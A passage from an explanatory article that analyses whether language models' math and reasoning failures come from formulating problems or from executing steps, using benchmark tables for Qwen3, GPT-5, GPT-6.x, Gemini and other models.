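The last column divides the gain by the share of stories the model failed, here 27.2 / 59.9, or 45%.

| Model | Original wording | Stories | Gain in points | Share of story failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.6 | 3.6 | 8.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.4 | 19.5 | 20.9 | 26% |
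| Qwen3-4B | 67.3 | 40.1 | 27.2 | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2 | 47.1 | 22.1 | 42% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5 | 51.7 | 24.8 | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.6 | 56.1 | 19.5 | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 12.5 | 56% |

The smallest model and the strongest, GPT-5, gain the fewest points from being given a correct formulation. The smallest can't solve most of the problems even when they are well stated. GPT-5 already formulates most of the story problems well enough to solve them, so it has few failures left to fix. The models in between gain more because they can often use a correct formulation but can't reliably produce one.

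A simple formula describes this pattern. Suppose a model formulates a share *f* of the stories correctly and solves a share *e* of problems that are already formulated. If the two are independent, then

accuracy on stories = *f* × *e*

gain = *e* − *f* × *e* = *e* × (1 − *f*)

The gain is small when *e* is close to 0 or *f* is close to 1. Dividing a model's story score by its original score gives an estimate of *f*, which is 31% for Qwen3-0.6B, 60% for Qwen3-4B and 86% for GPT-5. When Cao and colleagues asked these models to write out the formulations for the same four sets, the models got 39%, 56% and 79% right. The two estimates come from different tests but differ by less than 9 points for all seven models, so the formula fits fairly well.

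GPT-5's gain of 12.5 points is small, but it removes more than half of the model's failures, as the last column of the table shows. From Qwen3-4B upwards, the share of failures removed stays between 42% and 56% with no clear trend, so formulation seems to matter about as much to the failures of a large model as to those of a mid-sized one. Only the two smallest models differ, because they usually fail the original problem too.

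How much a model gains from seeing the original problem instead of the story seems to depend on how well it solves stated problems, not on its size. OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, which was trained specially for mathematics, solved 56.5% of the original problems but only 20.3% of the stories. That gain of 36 points is far larger than Qwen3-1.7B's, and larger than the 21.5 points gained by the 32-billion-parameter OpenMath-Nemotron model. The difficulty of the problems matters for the same reason. On the easier MATH-500 problems, Qwen3-0.6B solved 62.4% of the originals and gained 19.8 points, while Qwen3-32B gained only 9.4.

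The calculation has several weaknesses:

- **Extra work in the stories.** The second kind of story also adds work, so the original wording removes more than the need to formulate. With the first kind alone, the gains are smaller but follow a similar pattern: 5.9 points for Qwen3-0.6B, 21.3 for Qwen3-4B, 14.5 for Qwen3-32B and 8.3 for GPT-5.
- **Familiar problems.** Some models may have seen the original AIME problems in training. This would raise their scores on the original wording and exaggerate the gain.
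- **Few families.** Six of the seven models are from the Qwen3 family. Models that DeepSeek distilled into Qwen show a similar pattern, with gains of about 13 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 20 at 7 billion, 26 at 14 billion and 23 at 32 billion.
- **One strong model.** GPT-5 had a single attempt at each problem. DeepSeek-R1 also solved 90% of the originals but gained 24 points, so a small gain is not typical of every strong model.

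### Other kinds of help

The results from giving models the formulas partly fit this account. On AtmosCoder-Bench, the strongest model gained the least from the formulas, as in ContextMATH, but the smallest model gained the most. Python did the smallest model's arithmetic, so weak calculation could not limit its gain.

The first-step results fit less well. Without help, OLMo-7B was much weaker than Mistral-7B, but it gained far more from GPT-4's first steps. All six models were small, so the experiment can't show whether large models gain less.

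Sinha and colleagues' running totals do support the claim that execution improves with size, since larger models kept them correct for many more steps.

A better test comes from Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Primitive*, who gave 12 models the key idea behind each problem. They used 182 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The key idea, which they call a *primitive*, is a short statement of why the problem can be solved, such as a quantity that never changes or a reformulation that makes a theorem apply. It is not a calculation or a full proof. These are the results for four of the models, in percent:

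| Model | Solved alone | Solved with the key idea | Share of failures removed | Key idea identified without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | 13.2 | 32.4 | 22 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.4 | 56.0 | 40 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 52.8 | 78.6 | 55 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0 | 86.8 | 60 | 82.4 |

All 12 models gained between 18 and 30 points, with no clear peak at any size, whereas the gains in ContextMATH rose and then fell with model size. GPT-5.4 gained 19.8 points, about as much as the much weaker R1-Distill-7B. The questions are much harder than AIME, though, so even GPT-5.4 had many failures left to remove. The share of failures removed does follow a pattern similar to ContextMATH's. It is lowest for the weakest model and more than half for the two strongest in the table.

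Xing and colleagues conclude that finding the key idea is the main bottleneck. Across the models, 83.6% of failures were on problems where the model had not identified the idea when asked. But some of these failures may have had other causes, because a model can solve a problem without stating the idea in advance. Qwen3.6-27B solved more than twice as many problems as it had identified ideas for, and the idea often appeared about a quarter of the way through its working.

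The supplied ideas may also have given extra help. GPT-5.4 solved 36 more problems with them but had failed to identify the idea in only 32, so at least four of the added solutions came from problems where it could already state the idea. GPT-5.4 had drafted the ideas with access to the reference answers and solutions, and human experts then reviewed them. When GPT-5.4 wrote the ideas from the problems alone, the gain for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini fell from 21.4 to 13.2 points. A step-by-step plan written the same way gave a gain of 9.9 points.

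Finding such an idea doesn't fit neatly into formulation or execution. The questions are already stated mathematically, so most of the formulation is done, but the solver still has no steps to carry out. Finding an idea is more like choosing a plan, but the ideas helped more than the plans did.

### Comparing the solutions themselves

Lin and Huang (2026), in *Where Larger Models Excel*, compared the written reasoning of large and small models. They paired Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-8B, and gpt-oss-120b with gpt-oss-20b, on problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming. For each pair, they kept the questions on which the larger model's success rate over ten attempts was at least 60 percentage points higher. This left 115 questions for Qwen3 and 106 for gpt-oss. They then had Gemini 3 Pro list what the larger model had done better.

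The most common theme was the use of constraints. The larger models more often found the conditions a solution had to satisfy, including unstated ones, and used them to rule out possibilities and check their steps. The smaller models relied more on trial and error. In programming, the larger Qwen3 model also kept better track of variables as they changed.

These advantages span both stages. Finding an unstated condition is part of formulation, while checking a step against it or updating a variable is part of execution. The method can't show which advantage mattered more, because Gemini was told which solution was correct and had to list reasons why that solution succeeded. The list could have included differences that did not affect the answer.

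### The strongest models of late 2026

The best current models make too few errors on many tests to compare mistakes in setting up the problem with mistakes in carrying out the steps. GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, made no mistakes on the quantum field theory problems. One alternative is to look for mistakes on easy tasks.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short problems that people usually find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% correctly. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of all the models' wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

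The 73% share for perception errors can't be generalized to other problems, because 58% of the 544 problems include an image and the researchers chose problems that at least one model had failed. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, labeled the causes of the errors. Gemini 4 Carbon chose the same cause in 84% of cases, but people only spot-checked the labels.

The figure also reflects the weaker models more than the strongest ones. Based on the published error rates, the five top-ranked models gave only 9% of the wrong answers, while GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite together gave a third.

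A stricter score gives a better view of the top models. To pass, a model has to answer four related versions of a problem correctly four times each:

| Model | Mathematical and algorithmic tasks | Reasoning and language | Spatial tasks | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 96.0% | 83.7% | 85.6% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 69.9% |

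Vision is clearly the weakest area for Gemini 4 Carbon. GPT-6.2 Astra scores lowest in reasoning and language, but that category has only 18 groups of problems, so two failed groups would account for the whole shortfall. The best models still do poorly on harder visual tasks. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which included GPT-6 Astra, counting accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%.

Mistakes in simple text procedures, such as reversing or sorting a list, still come mostly from small models. Kelly and colleagues found 132 such mistakes, and five models, the smallest and fastest from their companies, made 111 of them (84%). These five made about 59% of all wrong answers, so their higher overall error rate doesn't fully explain their share of these mistakes. In 42 of the 132 cases, the model worked out the right result and then wrote a different final answer.

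### Do two stages still describe the failures?

Perception is better treated as a stage of its own than as part of formulation. A model that counts five mugs instead of four puts a wrong number into what may be a correct calculation. This resembles an error in parameter extraction, but the usual remedies for formulation errors don't seem to fix it. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score on mathematical and algorithmic tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its vision score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%, so more reasoning does little for a model that has misread the image.

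Other failures still fit the division between setting up a problem and carrying out the steps. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved a well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one it was given, or accepted a false premise. These are failures to set up the problem as stated, much like the physics errors in which a familiar result replaced the required one.

Errors on planning tasks are harder to classify by stage. *PlanningBench* (2026), which tested GPT-5.4 among other models, puts 61% to 84% of each model's errors under "wrong calculation or assignment" and only 4% to 20% under omitted constraints. The larger category also covers scheduling and logical errors, so these figures don't clearly show that execution is the weaker stage. A model that gives two people the same time slot may have calculated badly or misunderstood the rule.

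Many of the remaining failures are also inconsistent. Each model in Kelly and colleagues' test attempted every problem six times. On average, about half of the shortfall in the strict score came from problems that a model failed every time, and the rest came from problems that it sometimes solved. The model could complete every stage of the problems in the second group, but not reliably. Labelling one failed attempt would show where it went wrong, but another attempt at the same problem might fail at a different stage or succeed.
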